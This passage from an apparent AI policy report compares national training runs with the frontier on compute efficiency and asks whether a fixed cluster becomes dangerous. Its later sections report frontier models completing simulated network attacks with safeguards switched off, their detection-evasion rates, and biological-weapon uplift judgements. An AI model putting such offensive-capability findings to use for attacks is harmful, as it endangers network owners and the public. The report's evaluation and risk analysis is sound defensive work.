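A fixed cluster converges more slowly than the $1,000 developer because its chips never improve. Without the hardware gain, and with frontier compute growing 5× a year, the same formula puts the peak gap in loss 3.6 years after the two budgets were equal if methods improve 3× a year, and 2.6 years after if they improve 6×. The example cluster's budget was frontier-sized in 2023, so its gap would peak in 2026 or 2027. This date depends heavily on the exponent. Gundlach and colleagues also try the older value of 0.057, which moves the example cluster's peak to the early 2030s.

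Under the formula, the gap in loss for the 3× case peaks at about 0.04, or roughly 2% of the total, when the frontier model has 340 times the cluster's effective compute. Gundlach and colleagues also calculate how much text an ideal observer would have to see to be 95% sure which of two models predicts it better. For a gap of 0.04, the observer would need only about 70 tokens, or a few lines. After the peak, the gap takes more than six years to halve. Over a planning period of five or ten years, a state would see the gap widen and then plateau for a long time, with very little convergence.

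The evidence for convergence in training is also thin. Gundlach and colleagues show that models sold for $0.50 to $1 per million tokens have been catching up with the best models on MMLU-Pro. Those prices reflect running costs, and a model that is cheap to run may have been distilled from a very expensive one. The researchers had only a rough proxy for training budgets, the parameter counts of open models. They call those data inconclusive and say the gap looks constant or growing. They are also unsure whether the argument covers reinforcement learning and synthetic data, where models no longer converge on a fixed body of human text.

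### Abilities with a ceiling and abilities without one

A year later, the group qualified its claim. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) prove that whether small budgets converge depends on the measure. A measure is "meek" if the gap between the two developers tends to zero when both have exponentially growing effective compute and one grows faster. Otherwise it is "mighty". Every measure with an upper limit is meek, because both developers approach the limit. A measure without a limit is meek only if it grows more slowly than log log C, which is extremely slow, so nearly every unlimited measure in use is mighty.

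The same ability can often be measured on a scale with a limit or on one without. A chess engine's win rate against humans can't exceed 100%, and an engine on any budget smartphone now reaches that. Playing strength against other engines has no such limit, and the engine on the bigger computer still wins. Similarly, the error rate on a test can't fall below zero, but the number of nines in a reliability of 99.9…% can keep rising. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, halving the error takes about 90 times the compute. If compute requirements fall 3× a year, the example cluster would gain the equivalent of that in about four years, and a frontier developer whose compute also grows 5× a year would gain it in about 20 months.

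The most policy-relevant measure of this kind is the time horizon tracked by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes with 50% success. According to METR, the frontier's horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, attributes 46% of this growth to better methods and the rest to more compute. With the better methods but no added compute, a cluster's horizon would double about every nine months. In two years it would grow sixfold, while the frontier's would grow nearly 50-fold. On tasks that take a person one hour, however, the gap would close as both approached a 100% success rate.

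Fogelson and colleagues conclude that neither secrecy nor scale-dependent methods would overturn the result in the long run. In their model, scale-dependent methods have the same effect as faster growth in the leader's compute, which does not change whether a measure is meek. Secrecy could slow the small developer's progress substantially, but small budgets still converge on meek measures as long as some shared progress continues. They note that their framework does not cover contests that only the best model can win, because even a vanishing lead is enough to win those.

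For a fixed cluster, the distinction between the two kinds of measure is more useful than the original claim. The frontier's lead will eventually stop mattering for tasks where performance has a ceiling, but the cluster falls further behind every year on longer projects and in contests. Many real purposes involve both kinds of measure. For example, performance at finding a known class of software flaw has a ceiling, but finding the flaws before a better-equipped defender patches them is a contest.

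### Whether efficiency raises spending at the top

An essay from Epoch AI argues that cheaper training makes the leading developers spend more, whereas many commentators predicted after DeepSeek's V3 and R1 that developers would need fewer chips. The essay gives two reasons. Better methods raise the performance that a large run can be expected to reach, which makes large runs more attractive. They also make AI services cheaper, and if AI can replace other inputs such as human labour, customers will buy so much more that total spending rises.

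Supporters of this view often invoke the Jevons paradox, the observation that using a fuel more efficiently can increase its total consumption. The essay rejects the analogy because the rebound in modern energy markets is usually too small to outweigh the saving. The outcome for AI depends on how readily it substitutes for other things. As computation became vastly cheaper, US spending on computing infrastructure rose from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of GDP in 2000. After 2000, its share of GDP shrank even though prices kept falling, perhaps because people who already had a computer or a phone gained little from a second one.

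The essay's main evidence for AI is that compute spending grew more than a thousandfold while training became much more efficient. This rules out the claim that efficiency always reduces spending, but it does not show that efficiency caused the increase, since new products and optimistic investors could have raised spending anyway. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, so a leading developer does not always put efficiency gains into a larger final training run, even if it uses the saved compute for other work.

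Mertens and colleagues' results support the same conclusion, though less strongly than they appear to. Between the best model in the first year of their data and the best in the last, training compute rose nearly 5,000-fold, and the share of performance explained by compute rose from 77% to 88%. Extra compute alone could account for the whole improvement. But the first-year model is Meta's Llama 2 70B, which by their numbers used about 8e23 FLOP, and GPT-4 already existed and had used about 25 times as much. The compute figure for the last-year model, GPT-4.5, is an outside guess. From GPT-4 to Grok 4, compute rose 24-fold in 28 months, or about 4× a year, which is still faster than the 3× a year from better methods.

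The rebound argument and the convergence argument are compatible. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the leader's spending rises 3.6× a year, and in their model small budgets still converge on measures that have a ceiling. The rebound matters for measures without a ceiling, where it determines how quickly the fixed cluster falls behind.

An end to the rebound would not let the cluster catch up either. If AI products saturated their markets and frontier training compute stopped at 5e26 FLOP, the leaders would still have 16 times the cluster's budget and the same methods. The lag would settle at 2.5 years if methods improved 3× a year, or 1.6 years at 6×. It can close only if useful performance reaches a ceiling, the cluster gets new chips, or it uses a model trained by somebody else.

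### Whether the requirement will keep falling

All these projections extend past rates of efficiency progress into years when its causes may change. One possible cause is the growth of compute itself, since researchers need chips to test new methods. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, make this the only cause. Let A be the quality of methods and E the compute spent on experiments:

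yearly change in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The parameter β sets how much harder ideas become to find as methods improve, and λ sets how much extra experiments help. After a while, A grows at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If the growth rate of compute halves, so does the growth rate of methods, and growth in the time horizon slows in proportion.

The paper applies this to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. It projects that a model that completes one-month tasks with 50% reliability would arrive in 2033, rather than in 2029 if compute kept its past trend. At 80% reliability, the projected delay is seven years.

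Their test of the theory covers only the Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, within which methods are constant and only scale changes. In these families, the logarithm of time horizon rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute, and one common slope explains 91% of the variation. This supports the link between compute and ability, but it does not test the link between experiments and new methods, on which the slowdown in efficiency depends.

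In this model, efficiency progress depends on the whole field's compute, because a fixed cluster gets most of its methods from elsewhere. Suppose frontier compute growth drops from 5× a year to 2.2×, which is half the rate on a logarithmic scale. Efficiency progress would drop from 3× to 1.7× a year, and the cluster's wait to train a Grok 4-level model would double to five years. However, its share of frontier compute would fall only fivefold in two years, rather than 25-fold.

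Tadepalli asks whether methods could instead improve faster and faster with no growth in chips or staff, because AI systems do more of the research. In his model, AI research consists of many tasks, all of them necessary. Progress lets AI systems do a larger share of the tasks, which he calls capability, and do more work per unit of compute on the tasks they can already do, which he calls efficiency. The acceleration sustains itself only if both improve fast enough. Without capability gains, the tasks left to humans limit the pace of research, and without efficiency gains, a fixed stock of chips has to be spread over more and more tasks.

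For each condition he calculates how many times the quantity doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Above one, progress accelerates, and below one it fades. Capability comes out at 3.45, well clear of the line. Efficiency has grown 0.92 a year in logarithmic terms, or 2.5×, while research staff at the leading laboratories grew 0.86, which gives

0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. When he drew all the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 draws. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an acceleration, only the share of draws from ranges he chose to span the published evidence. A more robust result, he says, is that efficiency is the likely bottleneck, since it is the lower of the two ratios in 80% of draws. The rate of efficiency progress is also the largest source of uncertainty about whether progress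 accelerates. Knowing it would remove 45% of that uncertainty, more than all the other inputs together. Among the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, none accelerates. Among the fastest fifth, 85% do.

That rate differs slightly from the one that applies to a fixed cluster's training runs, because Tadepalli needs the efficiency of running models, which determines how many automated researchers a stock of chips can support. He gives half the weight to falling prices for open models and splits the rest between the text-prediction study, the image-classification study and the MIT experiments. The MIT figure is by far the lowest, at 0.09 a year. Leaving it out raises the ratio from 1.07 to about 1.26, so the decision to include one small set of experiments changes the result considerably.

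His model also leaves out experiment compute, which Whitfill and colleagues treat as the only input. Because each model omits the constraint that drives the other, neither result is evidence against the other. An appendix by Tadepalli allows a partial comparison. Counting experiment compute as a research input raises the growth of research effort from 0.86 to 1.15 a year and lowers the ratio to 0.80, which is below the threshold. Given how much compute researchers now use to validate methods, it seems safer to plan for a gradual slowdown when compute growth slows, though the evidence is too weak to rule out an acceleration.

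Even if methods improved faster, a fixed cluster might benefit little. The automated researchers would run inside the leading companies, on far more chips than the state has. Pilz and colleagues noted in 2023 that leaders could use such systems to raise their own compute efficiency further. If the companies kept the results secret, the compute they needed for a given ability would fall quickly, while the requirement for everyone else would fall at the old rate or more slowly. Outsiders estimate the catch-up rate from published work, so their estimates would reflect the change late or not at all.

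## What national training runs have reached

State-backed teams in Switzerland, the United Arab Emirates, South Korea and India trained large language models from scratch in 2025 and early 2026 and published enough detail to estimate the compute they used. These runs can be used to check the projected rates of 3×, 6× and 20× a year. In the comparisons below, three of five models needed more compute than the slowest rate predicts. The other two needed less, but that result relies on scores their developer measured itself.

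### Five runs and their compute

The estimates below use the same formula as before, 6 × parameters × training tokens. It includes only the parameters active for each token, which means all of them in a dense model but only some in a mixture-of-experts model.

*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) describes a dense model that a team mostly from EPFL, ETH Zurich and CSCS trained on up to 4,096 chips. *K2-V2* (K2 Team, 2025) describes a dense model of the same size from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi. A.X K1 is a mixture-of-experts model from SK Telecom, a Korean telecoms company with a government grant. The Indian startup Sarvam AI trained two mixture-of-experts models on chips provided by the government's IndiaAI Mission. Sarvam AI reports their token counts, and Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026) lists their active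 parameters.

| Model | Country | Active parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | Switzerland | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3e24 |
| K2-V2 | UAE | 70 billion | 12.25 trillion | 5.1e24 |
| A.X K1 | South Korea | 33 billion | 10 trillion | 2.0e24 |
| Sarvam-105B | India | 10 billion | 12 trillion | 7.2e23 |
| Sarvam-30B | India | 2.4 billion | 16 trillion | 2.3e23 |

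All five runs are small for a national cluster. The largest, Apertus, used about a fifth of the example cluster's 90-day compute budget and less than a third of GPT-4's training compute.

The figures leave out trial runs and post-training. For K2-V2 they also leave out mid-training, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning in which the team added long documents and worked examples of reasoning. Leaving out fine-tuning barely changes the totals, since K2-V2's three passes over 17.4 billion tokens took less than half a percent of the compute used for pretraining.

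### A.X K1 from plan to result

SK Telecom built A.X K1 in about four months for the Korean government's sovereign AI project. According to SK Telecom's *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026), the team started from its time and its chips. It had 1,024 H200s, which match the H100's peak speed but have more memory, for about 75 days. It expected 3.84e14 FLOP per second from each chip, or 39% of the 16-bit peak, which is very close to the 40% in the worked case:

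1,024 × 3.84e14 × 6.48e6 seconds ≈ 2.55e24 FLOP

The team then chose a model size and a number of tokens to fit this budget.

In the first configuration SK Telecom tested, each chip delivered only 95 trillion FLOP per second, less than 10% of peak. The parts of a mixture-of-experts model constantly exchange data, and the software that handled these exchanges ran poorly on the rented cloud network. Splitting the model differently across the chips raised the speed to 261 trillion. Using 8-bit arithmetic and merging some operations raised it to 302 trillion, or about 30% of peak. That was still below the plan, so the company expanded to 1,536 chips after several days. Pretraining took about 73 days in all.

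The formula gives 6 × 33e9 × 10e12, or 2.0e24 FLOP. The run took up to 2.7 million chip-hours, so the chips averaged about 2e14 useful FLOP per second, a fifth of their peak. This average is rough because the formula omits part of the work and the three training stages add up to 9.3 trillion tokens rather than 10 trillion. If other national teams also reach only 20% of peak on a first run, their run budgets are half as large as the worked case assumes. With compute requirements falling 3× a year, that adds eight months to the wait before a team can train any given model.

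DeepSeek's R1 is a good reference for A.X K1 because it was close to the frontier when it came out in January 2025 and its compute is fairly well known. Its base model, DeepSeek-V3, has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3e24 FLOP by the same formula. R1 scores 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test, and A.X K1 scores 74.0%. The saving after one year was therefore

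3.3e24 / 2.0e24 ≈ 1.7×

If training-compute requirements fell 3× a year, 1.1e24 FLOP would have been enough. The figure would be 5.5e23 FLOP at 6× a year and 1.6e23 FLOP at 20×. The run used almost as many chip-hours as DeepSeek-V3, which took 2.788 million.

The result looks much better against a less efficient model. Compared with Meta's Llama 3.1-405B of July 2024, which took 11 times as many chip-hours as DeepSeek-V3, A.X K1 saved a factor of about 11 in 18 months, or roughly 5× a year. This comparison favors A.X K1 because it writes out its reasoning before answering and Llama does not. Still, whether the run falls below or inside the 3–6× planning range depends on which older model it has to match, as one would expect from Rohin Shah's objection to MIRI's estimate.

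A.X K1's results against stronger models are also uneven. In SK Telecom's tests, it scores higher than DeepSeek-V3.1, a successor of V3, on a mathematics competition (89.8% against 88.4%), but lower on MMLU-Pro (81.5% against 85.1%) and much lower on questions about long documents (36.0% against 53.3%).

### The other runs against the projection

K2-V2 and Sarvam-105B can also be compared with R1 on GPQA Diamond. Sarvam-30B scores too low for that, so it is compared with the 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek distilled from R1. That model's base, from the Qwen2.5 family, took about 3.5e24 FLOP to train.

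Hernández-Cano and colleagues tested Apertus on a broader version of GPQA, where it scored 30.6%, not much above the 25% expected from guessing. MMLU is more informative. Apertus scores 69.6% on it, about the same as the 69.3% Google reported in April 2022 for PaLM, then one of the most capable models. PaLM had 540 billion parameters and trained on 780 billion tokens, which works out to 2.5e24 FLOP of training compute.

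A value below 1 in the "Compute saved" column means that the national model used more compute than the older one.

| National model (score) | Older model (score) | Years between | Compute saved | Saving predicted at 3× / 6× / 20× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B (69.6, MMLU) | PaLM (69.3) | 3.4 | 0.4× | 42× / 440× / 26,000× |
| K2-V2 (69.3, GPQA Diamond) | R1 (71.5) | 0.9 | 0.6× | 2.7× / 5× / 15× |
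| A.X K1 (74.0, GPQA Diamond) | R1 (71.5) | 1.0 | 1.7× | 3× / 6× / 20× |
| Sarvam-105B (78.7, GPQA Diamond) | R1 (71.5) | 1.1 | 4.6× | 3.3× / 7× / 27× |
| Sarvam-30B (66.5, GPQA Diamond) | R1's 32-billion-parameter student (62.1) | 1.1 | 15× | 3.3× / 7× / 27× |

Small differences in score mean little because the developers ran their tests differently. DeepSeek-V3.1 scores 77.9% on GPQA Diamond in SK Telecom's table and 75.4% in the K2 Team's. K2-V2 trails R1 by two points, which is no larger than the difference between those two results.

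The comparisons also cannot show how fast compute requirements are falling for national teams. Each compares one team's run with a run by a different, usually more experienced team, so the result reflects both a year or more of progress and a difference in skill. K2-V2 used about four times as much compute as a 3× annual fall in requirements would predict. If that factor stays constant, the team remains about 15 months behind but improves as fast as everyone else. If the team adopts new methods more slowly than others, the delay grows every year.

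To separate the effect of better training methods from that of more compute, a team would have to train two models some years apart on the same compute budget. The K2 models come closest to this comparison. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes the earlier model, which has 65 billion parameters and took 5.5e23 FLOP to train, about 35% less than Llama 2 70B, yet did better than Llama 2 70B in mathematics and coding. Its successor, K2-V2, used about nine times as much compute, so most of the improvement between the two K2 models could have come from the larger budget.

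### Why some runs needed more compute than predicted

Apertus is the largest miss, and its developers accepted restrictions that most laboratories do not. They used only openly available data and respected robots.txt, the file website owners use to tell crawlers to stay away. They applied opt-outs from January 2025 to pages that others had collected years earlier. They removed toxic text and personal information, and dropped post-training data without a permissive licence. The training text covers 1,811 languages, and about 40% of it is non-English.

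Covering many languages appears to have lowered Apertus's performance in English. Before post-training, it scores 65.2% on MMLU, which is in English, compared with 71.9% for OLMo 2 32B, another fully open model whose developers did not focus on many languages. Apertus is slightly ahead on the multilingual version, by 58.2% to 57.4%, and has the best result of all the models tested on XCOPA, a multilingual test of common sense. A state that wants a model for its own languages may find this a good trade, but English tests do not measure the benefit.

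But language coverage doesn't fully explain Apertus's results. Hernández-Cano and colleagues wrote a test of knowledge about Switzerland in English and four Swiss languages, and the 70-billion-parameter Apertus base model scores 60.2% on it. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B scores 72.7%, and even the 8-billion-parameter Apertus model scores 62.1%. On MMLU, the small Apertus model is less than four points behind the large one, although it took about a ninth of the compute to train. Hernández-Cano and colleagues note that this gap is smaller than in most model families, which means the large run gained unusually little from its extra compute. The published scores do not show whether the filtered data, the training settings or something else was responsible.

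Other developers got similar results with far less compute. In the same MMLU tests, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B scores almost seven points higher than Apertus, with about an eighth of its training compute. The chat version of the older K2 model scores four points lower than the finished Apertus, which took more than 11 times the compute.

Light post-training lowered the scores of Apertus and K2-V2, above all in mathematics and programming. Developers of the strongest reasoning models use reinforcement learning to reward answers that a program can check, and neither team had yet done this. Apertus gets 30.8% on a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 67.8% for Qwen2.5-72B. K2-V2 had only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The K2 Team expect reinforcement learning to improve its mathematics and science further, so making up some of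 its shortfall against R1 may take little extra compute.

When SK Telecom trained A.X K1, it could not use some efficient methods it knew about. It tried Muon, a newer algorithm for updating a model's parameters, but Muon slowed training in the company's software. A form of attention that needs less computation did well in small experiments but became unreliable when the team trained on long texts across many chips. The team also chose larger experts than theory recommends because it expected the model to distribute work among them unevenly. The company had four months and one large run, so these choices were sensible, but it could not safely get all the efficiency gains available in published papers.

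SK Telecom used some of the extra compute deliberately. It prioritized fast responses and broad knowledge over the most compute-efficient training because it expected many people to use the model.

### Why some scores flatter the run

A model trained "from scratch" does not start from another model's parameters, but its training data may still come from other models. SK Telecom used a group of open models, including its own, to turn difficult texts into step-by-step reasoning, and also prompted teacher models to write out knowledge about chosen topics. The K2 Team used OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b to generate most of the answers in its fine-tuning data, and had to filter out places where the output included reminders to answer as ChatGPT. The table excludes the teachers' training compute, so these runs only show what a state can do while stronger open models are available.

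K2-V2's score on GPQA Diamond rose mostly in the later stages of training. After 5.1e24 FLOP of pretraining, the model got 26.3%, no better than guessing. Mid-training raised this to 55.1%, and after fine-tuning the model reached 69.3% in its most thorough reasoning mode. The pretraining was probably still necessary, because later training draws on knowledge the model already has. In its quickest mode, the finished model gets 48.5%, so K2-V2 looks either much better or slightly worse than Qwen2.5-72B, which gets 50.5%, even though K2-V2's training compute is the same in both modes.

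The Sarvam models have the best results in the comparison, but their scores are the least reliable. Sarvam AI's *Sarvam-105B*, the published description of the larger model, reports a score of 78.7% on GPQA Diamond, between GLM-4.5-Air from the Chinese company Z.ai (75.0%) and gpt-oss-120b (80.1%). It also reports a higher MMLU-Pro score than either. Artificial Analysis ran its own tests and found Sarvam-105B well behind both models. It scored 18 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, compared with 23 for GLM-4.5-Air and 33 for gpt-oss-120b. (These scores are not comparable with the older index scores that MIRI used.) On difficult command-line programming tasks, Sarvam-105B succeeded 1.5% of the time and GLM-4.5-Air 20.5%.

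The smaller model also compares less well with its rival in independent testing than in its developer's own results. Sarvam AI's *Sarvam-30B* lists 80.0% on MMLU-Pro, close to the 80.9% it lists for a Qwen3 model of similar size, but Artificial Analysis scores the Qwen3 model at 22 and Sarvam-30B at 12.

One explanation is that Sarvam AI chose its training data with the well-known tests in mind, so that the scores overstate what the models can do elsewhere. The independent results do not prove this, and they are not all bad. Sarvam-105B beats GLM-4.5-Air by 25 to 21 on Artificial Analysis' combined score for tasks in which a model acts over many steps. It also activates slightly fewer parameters per token (10 billion against 12 billion), though about twice as many as gpt-oss-120b. The 4.6× and 15× savings are best read as upper limits. They show that a national team can match a former frontier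 model's score on a familiar test with far less training compute, but not that the new model can replace the older one.

### A small and selective sample

Five models from four countries are too few for a reliable average, and two of them come from one company. The sample probably overrepresents successful runs, because a government has little reason to publish a failed one. Developers also choose which benchmarks to publish.

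Many national models cannot be included in the comparison. LG's K-EXAONE 2.0, from August 2026, is one of South Korea's strongest models, scoring 82.2% on GPQA Diamond. According to its public description, LGAI-EXAONE's *K-EXAONE-2.0-750B-A37B*, LG more than tripled the size of its previous model and continued training it. The description gives no token count, and any compute total would also have to include the earlier model's training.

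LG's approach is interesting for a fixed cluster because it builds on the results of an earlier training run. The second round of training raised the share of real software problems the model solves from 49.4% to 68.2%, but the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test, slipped from 83.8% to 83.5%. Knowledge tests alone would therefore show almost no benefit from the second round.

On the remaining evidence, a state training its first large model should plan for compute requirements to fall 3× a year rather than 6×, and assume it will need a few times more compute than an experienced team. That multiple could be much larger if the state also restricts its data as strictly as the Swiss did. The Sarvam results would justify assuming a faster rate only if independent tests confirmed the company's own.

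### The EUROPA run

A European project could provide a better test. In February 2026, the European Commission and EuroHPC launched the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, which asked for a model with at least 400 billion parameters and suggested efficient designs such as mixture-of-experts. The winner will train on EuroHPC's supercomputers, and the model should outperform state-of-the-art systems on a range of tasks (EuroHPC JU, 2026). On 19 June 2026, the Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn. The model is to be open source and cover all 24 official EU languages (European Commission, *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026). The announcement does not give the consortium's compute allocation or a completion date.

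If EUROPA had the equivalent of 2.5% of JUPITER, or 600 chips, for a year, it would get about 7.5e24 FLOP at 40% utilisation, slightly more than Apertus used. At A.X K1's 20% utilisation, it would get half that. Training a mixture-of-experts model with 33 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 3e24 FLOP, which is within reach at either rate. A dense model with 400 billion parameters would need 3.6e25 FLOP for the same number of tokens, or almost five years on the same chips at 40% utilisation, so a model's total parameter count is a poor guide to the compute needed to train it.

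GPT-5, released in August 2025, took about 1e26 FLOP to train. Matching it at the end of 2026 would take about 2.1e25 FLOP if requirements fall 3× a year, 8e24 at 6×, and 1.5e24 at 20×. With that budget, a EUROPA run starting then would fall well short of GPT-5 at 3×, come close at 6×, and have more compute than it needs at 20×.

A match on independent tests would be strong evidence for a rate of about 6× or more, provided the consortium publishes its active parameter and token counts and says how much it relied on stronger models' outputs. A shortfall would be harder to interpret, because a model for 24 languages could trail on English tests for the same reasons Apertus does.

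## Whether a fixed cluster becomes more dangerous

A fixed-size national cluster can still train a better model every year, and some abilities of the best recent models could be used to do serious harm. The cluster therefore probably becomes more dangerous over time. But the models it trains are unlikely to be the main reason, because for most abilities, the state could download a comparable model long before it could train one.

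### The argument in steps

Pilz and colleagues expect dangerous abilities to appear first in the largest developers' models and then to spread as training gets cheaper, even if those developers never share anything. For a fixed cluster, the argument has four steps:

1. Some levels of ability are dangerous in themselves, even when better models exist.
2. Frontier models have reached some of these levels or come close.
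3. The compute needed to match those models falls every year.
4. A cluster of constant size will therefore eventually be able to train a dangerous model.

The first step relies on a distinction from *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* by Helen Toner, who works on AI policy. She separates policies that target the frontier, meaning the best models at any given date, from policies that target a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack the power grid. Toner argues that restricting a fixed capability gets harder every year as the cost of reproducing it falls. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon takes less and less uranium, until inspectors have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land.

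This applies less well to hacking than to biology, where a dangerous pathogen stays dangerous until someone develops a vaccine or treatment. OpenAI gives its highest cyber rating, Critical, to a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or that can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal. What counts as hardened changes as defenders improve, so a model that qualifies for the rating in 2026 may not qualify in 2030.

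Toner's examples also concern novices and terrorists. A state that owns 10,000 AI chips already employs specialists, and a model that greatly increases an amateur's abilities may add little to theirs. A state's model is dangerous if it outperforms those specialists or lets the state do far more of the same work.

### What frontier models can do in cyber attacks

The best public evidence for the second step comes from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks, and measures how far a model gets through an attack without human help. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in April 2026. The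 model also solved 73% of AISI's expert-level individual tasks. No model could solve any of these tasks before April 2025.

The later results come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* and *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

| Published | Model | Simulated network | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
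| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower (industrial systems) | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | Every completed run |

The first two ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. From the April result, AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access.

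Zero Energy is a harder test, because AISI gave it stronger security controls and did not plant a route for the attacker to find. The median successful run cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, as a state could with any model whose weights it held. The range was still easier to attack than a well-run company network. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), nobody was responding to incidents, AISI had turned off one of Windows' main protections for technical reasons, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. An official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the result a significant step up, but warned against reading it as proof that a model could evade a capable security team.

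Other evaluations of GPT-6 Astra had similar results. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, and in September Astra became the first model it rated Critical. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, concludes that offensive use of the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that the abilities Irregular observed did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Astra was clearly better than GPT-5.6 Sol at finding and exploiting flaws, but barely better at evading detection, succeeding in 52% of Irregular's tests compared with Sol's 51%. Evasion matters most against networks with good security teams, which AISI's ranges do not include.

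For cyber attacks, the second step has held for poorly defended networks since spring 2026 and for some better-defended ones since the autumn. It remains unproven for networks monitored by competent people.

### What the biology evidence shows

The evidence on biological weapons is weaker, and much of it consists of developers' judgements about their own models. In early 2025, OpenAI wrote in its system card for Deep Research, a research assistant, that its models were on the cusp of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Toner took this as a sign that preparations should already have begun. In June 2026, Anthropic judged in its system card for Claude Mythos 5 that the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards, but had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's judgement is more relevant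 here because a state is a well-resourced actor.

The experimental evidence is more reassuring. In a randomised trial with 153 novices in a biology laboratory, those with access to AI models from mid-2025 did not perform significantly better than those without. Evidently, a model can answer written questions well without helping novices much in the laboratory.

But the trial does not rule out a moderate effect. If the two groups were equal in size, a trial this small would miss a rise in the success rate from 50% to 70% more than a quarter of the time. The models it tested were also about a year old by the time Anthropic judged Mythos 5, and its participants were novices rather than the trained biologists a state would employ. The second step is therefore plausible but unproven for biology.

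Some biological abilities may not depend on frontier models. Pilz and colleagues note that specialised models, such as those that predict how viral proteins interact with a host, could help weapons development without needing much training compute. A 10,000-chip cluster could already train such a model, so falling compute requirements would make little difference to this danger.

### When the cluster could train such models

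The third step is the best supported, because the compute requirement falls in every serious estimate, but it is little help in predicting dates. The table uses the informal guess of 1e27 FLOP for Claude Mythos. Its figure for GPT-6 Astra, about 3e27 FLOP, is based on an assumed 5× yearly growth in frontier compute since Grok 4. The open-weight column is based on an assumed lag of four to seven months.

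| Model to match | First shown | Open-weight equivalent | Example cluster could start at 6× a year | At 3× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | August–November 2026 | Spring 2028 | Mid-2029 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | January–April 2027 | Spring 2029 | Late 2030 |

With a strong teacher model, and if compute requirements fall 20× a year, the cluster could start training a model equal to Mythos Preview in mid-2027, still more than half a year after an open-weight equivalent is projected. A first national team would probably take longer than estimated in the table, because most national training runs in 2025 and early 2026 needed more compute than expected even at the 3× rate. Cyber attacks also require skills that come largely from post-training, and several of those teams had done little of it.

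The conclusion in the fourth step is therefore probably right, as long as better methods keep appearing and reaching the state. But a fixed cluster falls further behind the frontier every year, so the wait for each new ability gets longer. If compute requirements fall 3× a year, the wait is a little over three years for Mythos Preview and a little over four for GPT-6 Astra. This gives everyone else more warning of each later ability that the state might gain by training its own models.

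### Open-weight models arrive first

The lag in the table comes from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. AISI tested GLM-5.2, then the most cyber-capable open-weight model, on 70 short tasks and on its ranges. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, it got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. The lag had been six to ten months for most of 2025. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry for Epoch AI, reports a similar lag for GLM-5.2's successor on different tests.

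The lag may not hold for the abilities in question. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 improved on earlier frontier models by much more than the trend predicted, and AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat that jump. In July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, placed Kimi K3, a new Chinese model due for open-weight release, significantly below the most recent frontier models. Even if the lag doubled to 14 months, an open-weight match for Mythos Preview would arrive in mid-2027, about when the cluster could start training such a model at the fastest of the three rates.

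This weakens the argument about training considerably. By the time a national team could train a model with a given cyber ability, anyone, including criminals and other states, could probably have downloaded one already. The state's own training run would then add little to the total danger.

The main exception is an ability that no developer releases. Companies might stop publishing the weights of their best models, or governments might forbid it. A state that can train its own model would then have an advantage over others, and it could start from the last open-weight model it downloaded before releases stopped. A ban on open weights would therefore slow the spread of a new ability but make the training capacity of national clusters more important.

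### What the cluster adds

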